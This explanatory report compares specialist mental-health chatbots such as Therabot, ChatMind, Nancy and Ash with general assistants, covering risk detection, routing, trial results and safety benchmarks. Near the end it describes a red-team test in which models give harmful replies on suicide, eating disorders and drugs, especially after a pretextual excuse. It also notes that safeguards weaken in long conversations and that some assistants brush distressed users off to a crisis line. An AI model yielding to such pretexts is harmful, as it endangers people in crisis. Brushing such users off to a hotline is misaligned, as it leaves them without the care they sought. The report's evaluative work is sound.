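# Specialist and general-purpose AI models for vulnerable users

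## The two designs and the people they are meant to protect

General assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are chatbots offered for almost any task. Specialist systems are chatbots or services built for one need or one group, such as people with depression. People in distress use both. To protect them, a developer can try to make the general assistant safe for everyone, or try to find the users at higher risk and send them to a narrower system tested for their needs.

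Most of the research on this choice concerns mental health, and much of it concerns suicide. Results from that field may not hold for other people at risk, such as a person with dementia who asks a chatbot about money.

### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

The firmest recent US figure comes from a poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, which found that 16% of adults had used AI in the past year for information about their mental health. The polling firm SSRS interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. KFF found that the share was 28% among adults under 30, and HAP, the Pennsylvania hospital association, quotes 8% from the same poll for people over 50.

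Other surveys found higher rates. A Rock Health survey cited in Fierce Healthcare's *AMA urges lawmakers to implement stronger safeguards for AI chatbots* found that 28% of AI users turn to chatbots to manage mental health or stress, but that share excludes people who don't use AI. Spichak's *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?* cites an October 2025 survey of more than 1,800 US adults in which 35% used AI tools for mental health support more than once a week. That weekly figure is twice KFF's yearly one, so the two are very unlikely to describe the same population, and KFF's sample is the safer guide.

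For comparison, 13.4% of US adults are in outpatient therapy, up from 9.5% before the post-pandemic rise. Insel (2026), in *Chatbot Safety*, thinks chatbots may overtake human therapists as a source of psychological support this year. KFF's 16% does not settle that, since looking up the symptoms of anxiety once is very different from weekly therapy.

Averages also hide the heaviest users, who matter most here. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (Birk, Kochhar and colleagues, 2026) cites phone data from over 6,000 young Americans, whose median use of generative AI apps was under a minute a day, while a small subset spent more than 40 minutes. Despite heavier use among the young, about half of adults under 30 said in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey that chatbots hurt people who use them as support for loneliness.

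### One message and five responses

A person might ask a general-purpose assistant for help with a job application, spend an hour on the cover letter, and then type that there is no point in sending it because they want to die. The company behind the assistant can prepare for such a message in at least five ways.

In the simplest design, the same model answers, and the company has trained it to answer well in such moments. Clinicians partly agree on what a good answer is. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describe a list that four licensed mental health professionals drew up for a 2025 study. A good reply names the risk openly, expresses concern, encourages the person to seek help, gives a specific resource and invites them to keep talking. The six models in that study did many of these things, but few of them consistently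 offered practical support or kept the conversation open.

The product can also use model switching, which moves the conversation to a different model within the same product, as ChatGPT now does in some sensitive conversations. The applicant doesn't have to do anything and may notice little.

The assistant can instead refer the applicant to a specialist chatbot outside the conversation. The applicant then has to install another app, perhaps create an account, and explain everything again to a system that doesn't have the cover letter.

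The usual response today is to refer the person to a human service, typically a crisis line such as 988 in the United States. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, the psychiatrist John Torous, who directs the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, paraphrased the standard reply for Hepburn as "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else." Saltz and Leibowicz doubt that this is adequate care. Clinicians who treat suicidal patients write a safety plan with them, which covers warning signs, ways of coping, people to call and how to put lethal means out of reach. An assistant that gives a phone number and breaks off the conversation has not provided such a plan, and may leave the person more alone than before.

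Finally, in a handoff, the company passes the applicant to a service or person who takes over the contact. Clinicians call a handoff "warm" when one provider personally connects a patient with the next. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that connected users directly to human support over suicide or self-harm. Participants at a Partnership on AI workshop the following month called the warm handoff a core and largely unsolved design problem.

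Model switching and handoff are both forms of routing, in which the system detects a sign of risk and sends the conversation to another model, product or person. A referral only tells the user where else to go. Every approach except the well-trained single model depends on first identifying which users need different treatment, and when.

### What makes a user vulnerable

A vulnerable user is someone more likely than most people to be harmed by a poor reply. The cause may be a lasting condition, the person's age or a temporary crisis, and the signs a detector can look for are different in each case.

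Among lasting conditions, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* singles out severe mental illness, which can impair judgment and distort thinking in ways that change how a person interprets a chatbot's replies. The academy found no guidance for clinicians or developers on how to assess or reduce those risks. The problem is harder to notice in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Nicholas Jacobson, a Dartmouth researcher who develops a therapy chatbot, told Spichak that language models may reinforce the habit of seeking reassurance that keeps the disorder going. If someone asks forty times whether the stove could still be on, each message is harmless by itself, and only a system that keeps a record of them could recognize the condition from the pattern.

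Age is easier in principle because it changes slowly and a company can attach it to an account once. But many minors can misstate their age, and a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old may need different protections.

The job applicant belongs to neither group. They may have no diagnosis, and nothing they entered at sign-up would have set them apart. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people can move toward a suicidal crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation. They add that past suicide attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of later risk, and that most AI systems have no access to that history.

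This is a serious complication for a design that must sort its users. A check at sign-up can identify age, and perhaps a diagnosis that the user chooses to disclose, but it will never identify the applicant. Software that reads each message will detect the applicant's plain statement but may miss the person with OCD altogether. Users whom the system moves because of a crisis also need a way back once it passes, or one bad evening will determine which product they use for months. The categories also overlap. A depressed 15-year-old who is thinking of suicide tonight fits all of them, and it is not obvious which specialist model should handle the conversation.

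The evidence covers these groups very unevenly. Saltz and Leibowicz name older people among the vulnerable populations but leave the differences between groups to future work, and there is little direct evidence on older people with cognitive impairment. Their primer cites World Health Organization figures showing that 73% of suicides happen in low- and middle-income countries, but the research it draws on is mostly American and in English. Even psychiatric patients are rarely studied. Birk and colleagues cite a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT in mental health, only six of which enrolled clinical populations.

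### How well a detector can sort them

Four quantities describe how well a detector does its work. Sensitivity is the share of people truly at risk whom it flags. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves alone. The base rate is how common the risk is among everyone screened. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are truly at risk, and it follows from the other three:

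positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The base rate matters more than most people expect. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% screens a million people. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

| Base rate | People at risk | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
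|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

A clinic might resemble the top row. A general assistant is much nearer the bottom, since most people use it for help with things like a spreadsheet or a recipe. At that end of the table, the same detector is wrong roughly eleven times for every time it is right.

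Real systems can do worse than this invented one. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care*, by a study group of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, describes a test of a language model's psychiatric diagnoses, which had a sensitivity of 76% and a positive predictive value of 39%. For every 100 diagnoses it should have made, the model made 76 and added about 119 wrong ones. Diagnosis is a different task from spotting a crisis, but a cautious detector can also be expected to catch most cases and flag many false ones.

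"At risk" can mean likely to die by suicide or in distress now. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. As a forecast of death, even an expert's "high risk" label therefore has a positive predictive value of 3 or 4%. Detecting present distress is more manageable than predicting death. The applicant's message is easy to recognize as distress, but it is hard to recognize in a remark about being a burden to others, which clinicians also treat as a warning sign.

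The harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. A crime novelist who asks about poisons is almost unaffected if the same model answers with more care, but being contacted by a stranger from a crisis service is a real intrusion. More drastic responses require a higher positive predictive value, which a company can usually achieve only by flagging fewer people and so missing more who are in danger.

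The share of at-risk users who reach the specialist is the sensitivity multiplied by the share of flagged users who follow the referral. If sensitivity is 90% and half of the flagged users follow the referral, 45 of every 100 at-risk users reach the specialist. The other 55 were either missed or declined to move, and they are still talking to the general assistant or to nobody.

### The case for specialists

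Jacobson began training models specifically for mental health in 2019, which led to the chatbot Therabot. He told Spichak that general assistants "can very often produce direct harm". A developer with one purpose can choose training material to suit it and teach the system to withhold reassurance when reassurance is the problem.

A narrow purpose also makes testing feasible. A clinically validated system is one that researchers have tested in people for its intended use, ideally in a randomised trial. Such a trial needs a defined group of patients and a defined outcome, and general assistants have neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), produced with the help of over 100 experts, concludes that general-purpose AI is used in so many sectors that comprehensive testing before release is very difficult. Fixing a system after release disrupts the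 people who already depend on it. The report also finds only limited evidence that current risk management works in practice, partly because few organisations report incidents or monitor for them.

The two designs also differ in accountability. If a company sells a product as a treatment for depression, regulators and courts can hold it to that claim. Whether a product legally counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, meaning what its maker says it is for. A company that offers an assistant "for anything" has made no specific claim about depression. Doctors' groups object to this gap, and the American Medical Association (AMA) argues that adoption has outpaced the safeguards that patients, especially young people, need.

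This shows that developers can test a specialist system properly, but advocates have weaker evidence that a given one is safer than a current general assistant. Jacobson says that his group's internal data show Therabot to be superior, but he will not run a trial against publicly available models because he considers it unethical to expose patients to them. That is a respectable reason, but it leaves outsiders with no way to check a developer's claim about his own product. Torous told the same reporter that general models are getting safer fast, and that companies selling mental health chatbots should test against them "to do a better job of justifying themselves".

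### The case for making general assistants safe

The strongest argument on this side is that people already use general-purpose systems. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, argues that general platforms have become a major source of mental health support whatever their makers intended, so regulators should deal with the platforms people have adopted. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that some avoid crisis lines for fear of involuntary hospitalisation. A specialist app mostly reaches people who have recognised a problem and looked for help with it, so it would probably have missed the applicant, who was looking for help with a cover letter.

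Every detector misses some vulnerable users, and some users refuse to move to the specialist, so the general assistant will always handle some of the conversations meant for the specialist. A company that routes its users therefore still has to make the general assistant safe, whereas a company with a good enough general assistant could do without a specialist.

A user's needs can also overlap. The applicant may be desperate because they have been out of work for a year, in which case working on the cover letter is both part of their distress and a step toward relieving it. A therapy chatbot that declines to discuss job applications would have to send them back to the general-purpose assistant.

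This design is weakest in long conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards are harder to maintain as a conversation goes on. Shannon Wiltsey Stirman, a psychologist at Stanford, warned in Spichak's article that after months of use a chatbot may respond to a disclosure quite differently from how it does in a simulated test. The heaviest users, who are the most likely to depend on the assistant, would then get its least reliable behaviour. Specialist systems may have the same problem, since some of them run on the same underlying models.

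### Whether this is the right question

That shared machinery is one reason to doubt the distinction between specialist and general-purpose models. Nelson, Kalinich and Torous (2026) published a viewpoint in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, titled *Specialized or General-Purpose—The Wrong Question for Mental Health AI Safety*. They write that a chatbot consists of a base model, an interface, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), safety guardrails and the setting in which people use it. Any of these layers can determine whether the system catches a warning sign. If a researcher reports only having "tested ChatGPT", readers can't tell which layers were present, and the result may not apply to the app people use on their phones. Torous also co-wrote the editorial by Birk and colleagues, which gives separate reasons to doubt the two labels.

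A specialist system can be a general model with a different prompt and stricter guardrails, and a general assistant that switches models can have a specialist inside it. It is therefore more useful to compare complete products as people encounter them than to compare the two labels. Birk and colleagues apply the same standard to human help. They count a "human in the loop" as a safety measure only when its designers specify who is responsible, what that person can see, when they act and what authority they have to change the care. A promise that a person will take over does little for the applicant if nobody is on duty to read the message.

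## Therapy chatbots tested against ChatGPT and against no treatment

In the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot, Jacobson's group at Dartmouth gave Therabot to 106 American adults, kept another 104 on a waiting list, and had staff monitor the conversations. Michael Heinz, a Dartmouth psychiatrist, published the results with Jacobson and others in NEJM AI in March 2025. They are good evidence that a specialist system can relieve symptoms, but they do not show whether ChatGPT would have done as well. Two later trials, of the chatbots ChatMind and Nancy, each included a group that used ChatGPT.

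### Therabot against a waiting list

The researchers recruited adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, accepting those whose questionnaire scores pointed to major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the Dartmouth centre behind Therabot, users sent 260 messages on average and spent about six hours on the app.

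All three trials measured depression with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9, or PHQ-9. People rate how often they had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so totals run from 0 to 27. *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal from the National Elf Service, reports that after four weeks scores had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points. Heinz and colleagues treat a drop of 5 points as clinically meaningful. Of these two groups, only the Therabot group reached that on average.

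Only the difference between Therabot's users and people on the waiting list, 3.5 points at four weeks, can count as Therabot's effect. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* makes this easy to miss because its main figure is a 51% average reduction in users' depression symptoms over eight weeks. That figure includes improvement that would have happened without Therabot, and people on the waiting list improved by more than half as much over the same period.

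The anxiety and eating-disorder scales have no agreed threshold for a meaningful change, so the effect size matters more for them. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At four weeks, d was large for both anxiety (0.84) and concerns about weight (0.82). These estimates are rough because each diagnostic group had so few people. For anxiety, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from about 0.4 to 1.3.

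Jacobson compares these results to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial had no therapy group, so he is comparing across studies with different patients and controls. His research centre says future trials should include an active comparison and in-person therapy.

### What the staff did

In *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, Jacobson described to Hepburn how Therabot was supervised. Staff monitored every message in near real time, whether or not software had flagged it. Separate classifiers estimated the risk of suicide, self-harm, violence, substance use and eating disorders in each conversation. When one of them detected danger, a red crisis button with links to emergency services and crisis lines began to flash in the app, and the system paged the research team, who then contacted the participant. The conversation with Therabot stayed open, because Jacobson thinks someone in crisis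 may refuse every other kind of help, and he would rather not withdraw the one they accept.

Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. They saw the replies only after the participants did, so to correct a mistake they had to contact someone who had already read it. Participants sent something like 26,000 messages, so staff reading the transcripts rarely had to intervene. But at the same rate per user, a service with a million users would need about 260,000 interventions over the length of such a trial.

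The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with a team of people monitoring it, and nobody knows how much of the benefit or the safety would remain without them. Heinz himself cautioned that no generative system is "ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Jacobson told Hepburn that later trials would rely more on the classifiers, since constant human reading cannot scale. As of August 2026, Valley News (2026) reported, Therabot was still available only in approved studies, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has yet to authorise any generative chatbot as a treatment.

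### What a waiting list cannot show

A waiting-list control group is much better than no comparison at all, because people tend to sign up for these studies when they feel particularly bad, and many would feel better weeks later without an app. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 US adults who used a model trained for mental health, the basis of the app Ash. Depression fell with a d of 0.93 within ten weeks. The study had no control group, so although this result looks better than most therapy, it could not separate Ash's effect from recovery that would have happened anyway. Results also varied between participants, and the researchers classed the course that 57% of them followed as non-responding.

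The waiting list in the Therabot trial controls for natural recovery but not for anything else that came with the app. Therabot's users got a daily prompt, could write to the chatbot at any hour, and knew they were receiving a new treatment, while people on the waiting list knew they were not. Volunteers put on a waiting list may also be disappointed or delay looking for other help, and either would make the app look better. The National Elf Service points out that about 27% of participants were also in some other treatment.

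Nearly all of these influences would also have been present if the researchers had given participants ChatGPT. Heinz told Valley News that there is "a big difference" between using Therabot and using ChatGPT for mental health symptoms, but his trial can't show whether that is true. Jacobson declined on ethical grounds to test Therabot against public models and left the comparison to others.

Jacobson told Hepburn that the versions in the trial ran on Falcon and Llama 2, two openly available general models that his team had retrained on dialogues written by experts. (Valley News reports that the team trained its own model from scratch, which conflicts with his account.) Most people who build a therapy chatbot instead instruct a general model to act as a therapist, which Jacobson considers the least effective method. An even more precise test would have given one group Llama 2 with such an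 instruction and another group the retrained version, under the same supervision. The difference between the groups would have measured the effect of the retraining.

*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports a small British trial that offered Wysa, a mental health chatbot, to patients in London who were waiting for talking therapy on the National Health Service. The trial randomised 76 people, two-thirds of them to Wysa, and lost 30 before the end. Average depression scores improved by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. With so few people left, the result can't rule out a benefit, but it shows that patients can improve on a waiting list without the chatbot, so before-and-after figures alone may overstate a chatbot's effect.

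### ChatMind and ChatGPT

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, published in April 2026, is the smaller of the two comparisons with ChatGPT. It is by Barbora Kuta and colleagues, most of them at Palacký University Olomouc in the Czech Republic. The specialist system was ChatMind, an app that follows solution-focused brief therapy. In each session the chatbot establishes the problem and what the person hopes for, then steers towards a small step they could take. Its makers built it with prompts and a fixed structure around a generative model, so the trial does not test the kind of retraining that Jacobson favours.

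One group had three ChatMind sessions a week for three weeks. A second talked to the ChatGPT app three times a week for at least ten minutes, with instructions to treat it as a therapy chatbot. The third only filled in questionnaires and agreed to avoid chatbots for psychological help. The trial ran between November 2024 and early 2025, when free ChatGPT accounts used GPT-4o up to a message limit and then switched to the smaller GPT-4o mini.

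Of 185 people who enrolled, 147 completed a valid first questionnaire and entered the analysis: 44 in the ChatMind group, 60 in the ChatGPT group and 43 in the untreated group. (The abstract describes all 185 as randomised, while the methods section gives 147.) The researchers compared each pair of groups on four questionnaires, covering depression symptoms, impairment from depression, anxiety and well-being. That makes twelve comparisons, and two were statistically significant. Both concerned the PHQ-9:

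| Comparison | Difference on the PHQ-9 | Cohen's d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatMind over no treatment | 2.67 points | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) |
| ChatGPT over no treatment | 2.47 points | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) |
| ChatMind over ChatGPT | 0.19 points | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |

The ChatMind result remained statistically significant, though narrowly, after correction for the number of tests. The ChatGPT result was exploratory and was not corrected. Neither chatbot reached the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues take as the smallest clinically important difference. The Therabot trial used a stricter threshold of 5 points. Among people who followed the instructions to the end, ChatGPT did very slightly better on depression.

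It would be a mistake to conclude that the two chatbots are equally good. The researchers calculated that 16 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a d of 1.24, and they set the minimum at 26 to allow for dropout. Psychotherapy for depression typically achieves between 0.11 and 0.61 by their own account, so they had planned to find an effect about twice the size of a good one. The trial ended up larger than that minimum, and a standard approximation gives a sense of what it could do:

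people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

A trial with 44 people per group can reliably detect a difference only if d is at least about 0.6, or about 3.4 points on the PHQ-9. It could therefore have reliably detected an advantage for ChatMind over ChatGPT only if that advantage was larger than the one either chatbot had over no treatment. To detect a small advantage (d = 0.2), the researchers would have needed about 400 people per group.

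The paper's dropout figures also conflict. In the text, 36% of the ChatMind group, 40% of the ChatGPT group and 35% of the untreated group failed to return the final questionnaire. In the table of participants, the dropout rates are 66%, 47% and 44%. The paper also reports much higher dropout from ChatMind, which fits only the table. If the table is right, the researchers had final answers from only 15 ChatMind users.

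ChatMind also kept fewer of its users, with 39% completing all nine sessions compared with 62% for ChatGPT. Kuta and colleagues suspect this was because users needed a promotional code to get into the app and its sessions were more rigid. The gap is notable because some participants were recruited through a wellness app from ChatMind's parent company, and their only reward was access to ChatMind. A specialist app would have to be much more effective than ChatGPT to make up for losing that many more users.

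### Nancy and ChatGPT

The specialist chatbot did better in the larger trial. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) randomised 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety equally to 28 days of Nancy, ChatGPT, an educational e-book or a waiting list. Nancy runs on PsyLLM, a language model built for psychological counselling, so it is probably more specialised than ChatMind. The researchers measured anxiety with the GAD-7, a seven-question questionnaire similar to the PHQ-9, with a maximum score of 21.

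| Nancy compared with | Advantage on the PHQ-9 (95% confidence interval) | d | Advantage on the GAD-7 (95% confidence interval) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.13 (0.59 to 3.66) | 0.44 | 1.58 (0.08 to 3.08) | 0.35 |
| E-book | 5.81 (4.38 to 7.23) | 1.10 | 3.35 (2.00 to 4.70) | 0.74 |
| Waiting list | 2.95 (1.54 to 4.35) | 0.61 | 1.90 (0.56 to 3.24) | 0.44 |

With about 125 people in each group, the trial was big enough to detect a difference of this size, and all six comparisons were statistically significant. The advantage over ChatGPT on anxiety is the least certain, since its interval almost reaches zero. Participants rated the two chatbots about equally empathetic and exchanged a similar number of messages with them per day of use, around 17 with Nancy and 16 with ChatGPT. If Nancy did work better, it was probably because of what it said rather than how warm it seemed or how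 long people talked to it.

The e-book result is a reason to be careful. Subtracting one row from another shows that ChatGPT users finished about 0.8 points better off than people on the waiting list, and e-book readers about 2.9 points worse off. It is hard to see how a self-help book, even a dull and ineffective one, could leave people that much worse off than waiting. Uneven dropout, the method for filling in missing answers, or the irritation of people who hoped for a chatbot and received a book could produce such a pattern, and any of these might also have distorted the ChatGPT comparison. It is also odd that the groups did not differ significantly in positive or negative mood, even though Nancy's users and the e-book readers were nearly six points apart on depression.

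In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues give no figures for dropout or safety and do not name the version of ChatGPT. A company would need these details before relying on the result to send its users to a specialist chatbot.

### How the two comparisons fit together

The trials' results are compatible. The interval in the ChatMind trial includes an advantage of up to 0.46 for the specialist, and Zhu and colleagues measured 0.44. The specialists also beat no treatment by similar margins, with ChatMind ahead by 2.67 points, Nancy by 2.95 and Therabot by a little more, at 3.5. The results differ for ChatGPT, which beat no treatment by 2.47 points in one trial and about 0.8 in the other.

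Several things could explain that. Kuta and colleagues told their participants to use ChatGPT as a therapist three times a week, which gave it some of the structure of a specialist product. The language was also different, and the model may have been too. Chance could account for much of it, given the small size of the ChatMind trial. On balance, the evidence leans towards a modest advantage for a purpose-built model in people with fairly mild symptoms, but it depends on one trial with a strange control group.

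The Olomouc trial also tested a version of ChatGPT that most people no longer use. More than a year passed between its last ChatGPT conversations and its publication. PsyPost describes GPT-4o as a former default, and OpenAI has since released several generations of models and retrained ChatGPT for conversations about distress. Specialist chatbots have changed too. Jacobson noted that Llama 2 had already gone through major revisions by the time he spoke about the Therabot results, and his team switches to newer models as they appear. Trials of this kind will always lag behind the products they test, so a company that wants to know whether today's specialist outperforms today's assistant will have to keep running new ones.

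Few other trials help compare specialist and general models. *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care*, a review from December 2025, found only four studies of whether ChatGPT reduces mental health problems, and their results were mixed. Other researchers have tested general models with special instructions, which are specialist in purpose but not in how they are built. In *Self-help AI psychological counseling system* (2025), Huang, Ding and colleagues turned GPT-4o into a counsellor through prompts alone and tried it on 202 people for two weeks. Depression, anxiety and loneliness all improved relative to a control group, but a week later only the improvement in anxiety remained. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, used GPT-4 with instructions to be empathetic and avoid intrusive questions.

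### Pooled results from many trials

Reviews that pool trials find a small to medium benefit for depression and less for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies with 1,301 participants and found an effect size (d) of 0.40 for depression. Eight studies of anxiety showed practically no effect. Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong (2026), in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, surveyed 14 earlier reviews, several of which put the effect on depression between about 0.3 and 0.6. They still judged the evidence inconclusive because the risk of bias was unclear, long studies were lacking, and few studies compared chatbots with ordinary therapy.

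The benefit may also fade. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 18 randomised trials with 3,477 participants. Improvement peaked at around eight weeks, and there was no substantial effect on depression or anxiety at a three-month follow-up.

Most of these averages describe older technology. Many of the chatbots in the reviews pick their replies from a prewritten set or follow a decision tree, so they could not have said most of the things that worry people about ChatGPT. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared the two types across 15 studies. Rule-based chatbots had a small but significant effect on depression, with an effect size of 0.27. The estimate for chatbots built on large language models was higher, at 0.41, but there were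 so few trials that its confidence interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55, a range that includes both serious harm and very large benefit.

ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a large, more recent trial in which 995 distressed university students were given a conversational AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a place on a waiting list for 12 weeks. The AI group ended 2.17 points lower on the GAD-7 anxiety scale than the therapy group, and most of that gap persisted three months later, unlike the earlier gains, which tended to fade. The AI group beat the waiting list by almost the same margin, 2.15 points, which means the group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety and was very easy to outperform. The AI group also beat the waiting list on depression, by 1.99 points, a smaller margin than any of the three specialists above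 achieved.

### The people and harms that symptom trials miss

These trials mostly leave out the users a company would most want to protect. The Therabot trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to its registry entry on Veeva. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone being treated for a psychiatric condition. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, a trial among Israeli students much like the one above, excluded people who had a severe psychiatric disorder or were currently in psychotherapy, and its average participant had only mild depression. Du and colleagues left studies of people at risk of suicide out of their review.

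These exclusions are reasonable, because researchers have a duty not to give an unproven chatbot to someone in danger, and an ethics committee may not let them. But the results apply only to people with mild or moderate symptoms who are well enough to volunteer, and can't be assumed to hold for someone with delusions. General assistants may do worst with such users. In the study that PsyPost reports, clinicians rated replies from several versions of ChatGPT, and every version was far more likely to respond poorly to messages with psychotic content than to ordinary ones. A trial that excludes people with psychosis can't detect that weakness or show whether a specialist chatbot shares it.

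These trials are also too small to detect rare harms. When nobody in a group of n people comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Kuta and colleagues recorded no safety incidents, but with only 44 people in the ChatMind group, serious harm could still affect one user in 15. The student trial reported no serious adverse events among 336 AI users, which only rules out rates above roughly one in 110. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 would probably not appear in any trial so far, but it would affect 100 people in every million users.

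Comparing two products is even harder. Suppose a general assistant seriously harms two in every 1,000 vulnerable users and a specialist harms one. Halving the harm would be an excellent reason to move people to the specialist, but a trial would need about 23,500 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The biggest trials of generative chatbots have hundreds of participants. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, which compared an app with digital workbooks, had 540 in total.

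Average symptom scores can also hide harm that does occur. If 99 people improve by three points and one becomes dangerously worse, that one person barely changes the average, and the trial still counts as a success. Researchers now mostly compare products on such harms by sending chatbots scripted messages from imaginary users in crisis, rather than waiting for real people to be harmed. They have tested Ash and several general assistants this way.

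## Ash and general models on the same safety tests

Ash is an emotional-support app from the New York company Slingshot AI. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to Ash's model and six general ones, then examined how Ash had handled 20,000 real conversations. Ash gave far fewer harmful replies than any of the six. But four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot, and the company has funded some of a fifth author's research, so the method warrants extra scrutiny.

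### How Ash works

Slingshot AI released Ash in July 2025, after 18 months of work and $93 million in investment, according to Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* (2025). In a presentation to the FDA, the company called Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress and relationships. Ash has since left the UK market.

Two separate systems check for danger. One is the conversational model that writes the replies. Slingshot trained it on psychotherapy data. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* that this data included more than 100,000 hours of anonymised transcripts. The company then refined the model with examples that clinicians had annotated. The model should recognise talk of suicide or self-harm on its own and point the user to a crisis line.

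The other system is a classifier that reads the user's messages but not Ash's replies. A quick check flags anything that resembles talk of suicide or self-harm, then a slower language model filters out false alarms. If the language model confirms the risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. Ash can keep talking normally under the banner, which makes sense when someone mentions a suicide attempt from years ago.

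The classifier and the conversational model can make different mistakes. One user had explained a private code to Ash, in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier missed the risk because no message mentioned self-harm. The conversational model decoded the messages and gave crisis resources.

### Harmful replies

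Stamatis and colleagues repeated four published tests. All the models scored close to 100% on two of them, so those tests could no longer tell the models apart. One consists of plainly unsafe requests, and the other of longer conversations in which a user tries to talk the model out of refusing.

A test from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, was harder. It has ten prompts each on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance use. The researchers sent every prompt 100 times and followed each reply with a harmless-sounding reason for asking. A language model then judged which replies were potentially harmful.

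| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Substance use | All prompts | All prompts, after the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 8.4% | 9.9% | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 35.1% | 4.1% | 17.2% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 18.0% | 31.0% | 20.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 40.1% | 19.8% | 22.7% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 38.1% | 24.5% | 25.1% | 75.7% |
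| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 58.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 68.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives the general models' range as 18.0% to 52.0%, which doesn't quite match DeepSeek V3's 17.2%.)

Ash's overall lead is large but uneven. DeepSeek V3 did better than Ash on substance use until the excuse was added, when DeepSeek's rate of harmful replies rose to 43%. The excuse, though flimsy, also raised Ash's rate on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake is most likely to be fatal, from 0.4% to 10.0%. That was no longer significantly different from the 10.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best general model in that category. Ash stayed well ahead on eating disorders, with 18% harmful replies against 34% for GPT-5, its closest rival.

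The GPT results also show that a model's brand is a poor guide to its safety. GPT-5.1 gave harmful replies more than twice as often as the older GPT-5, so a developer who upgraded would have had a worse result on this test.

The failure rates are less certain than they look, because each model's 3,000 replies were to only 30 different prompts. A model that always fails one of the ten prompts in a category and never fails the other nine will have a 10% failure rate. Ash's 9.9% on substance use could therefore come from a single prompt, and a different set of ten might reverse the ranking of Ash and DeepSeek V3. The gap between 6% and 52% is much too wide to explain this way.

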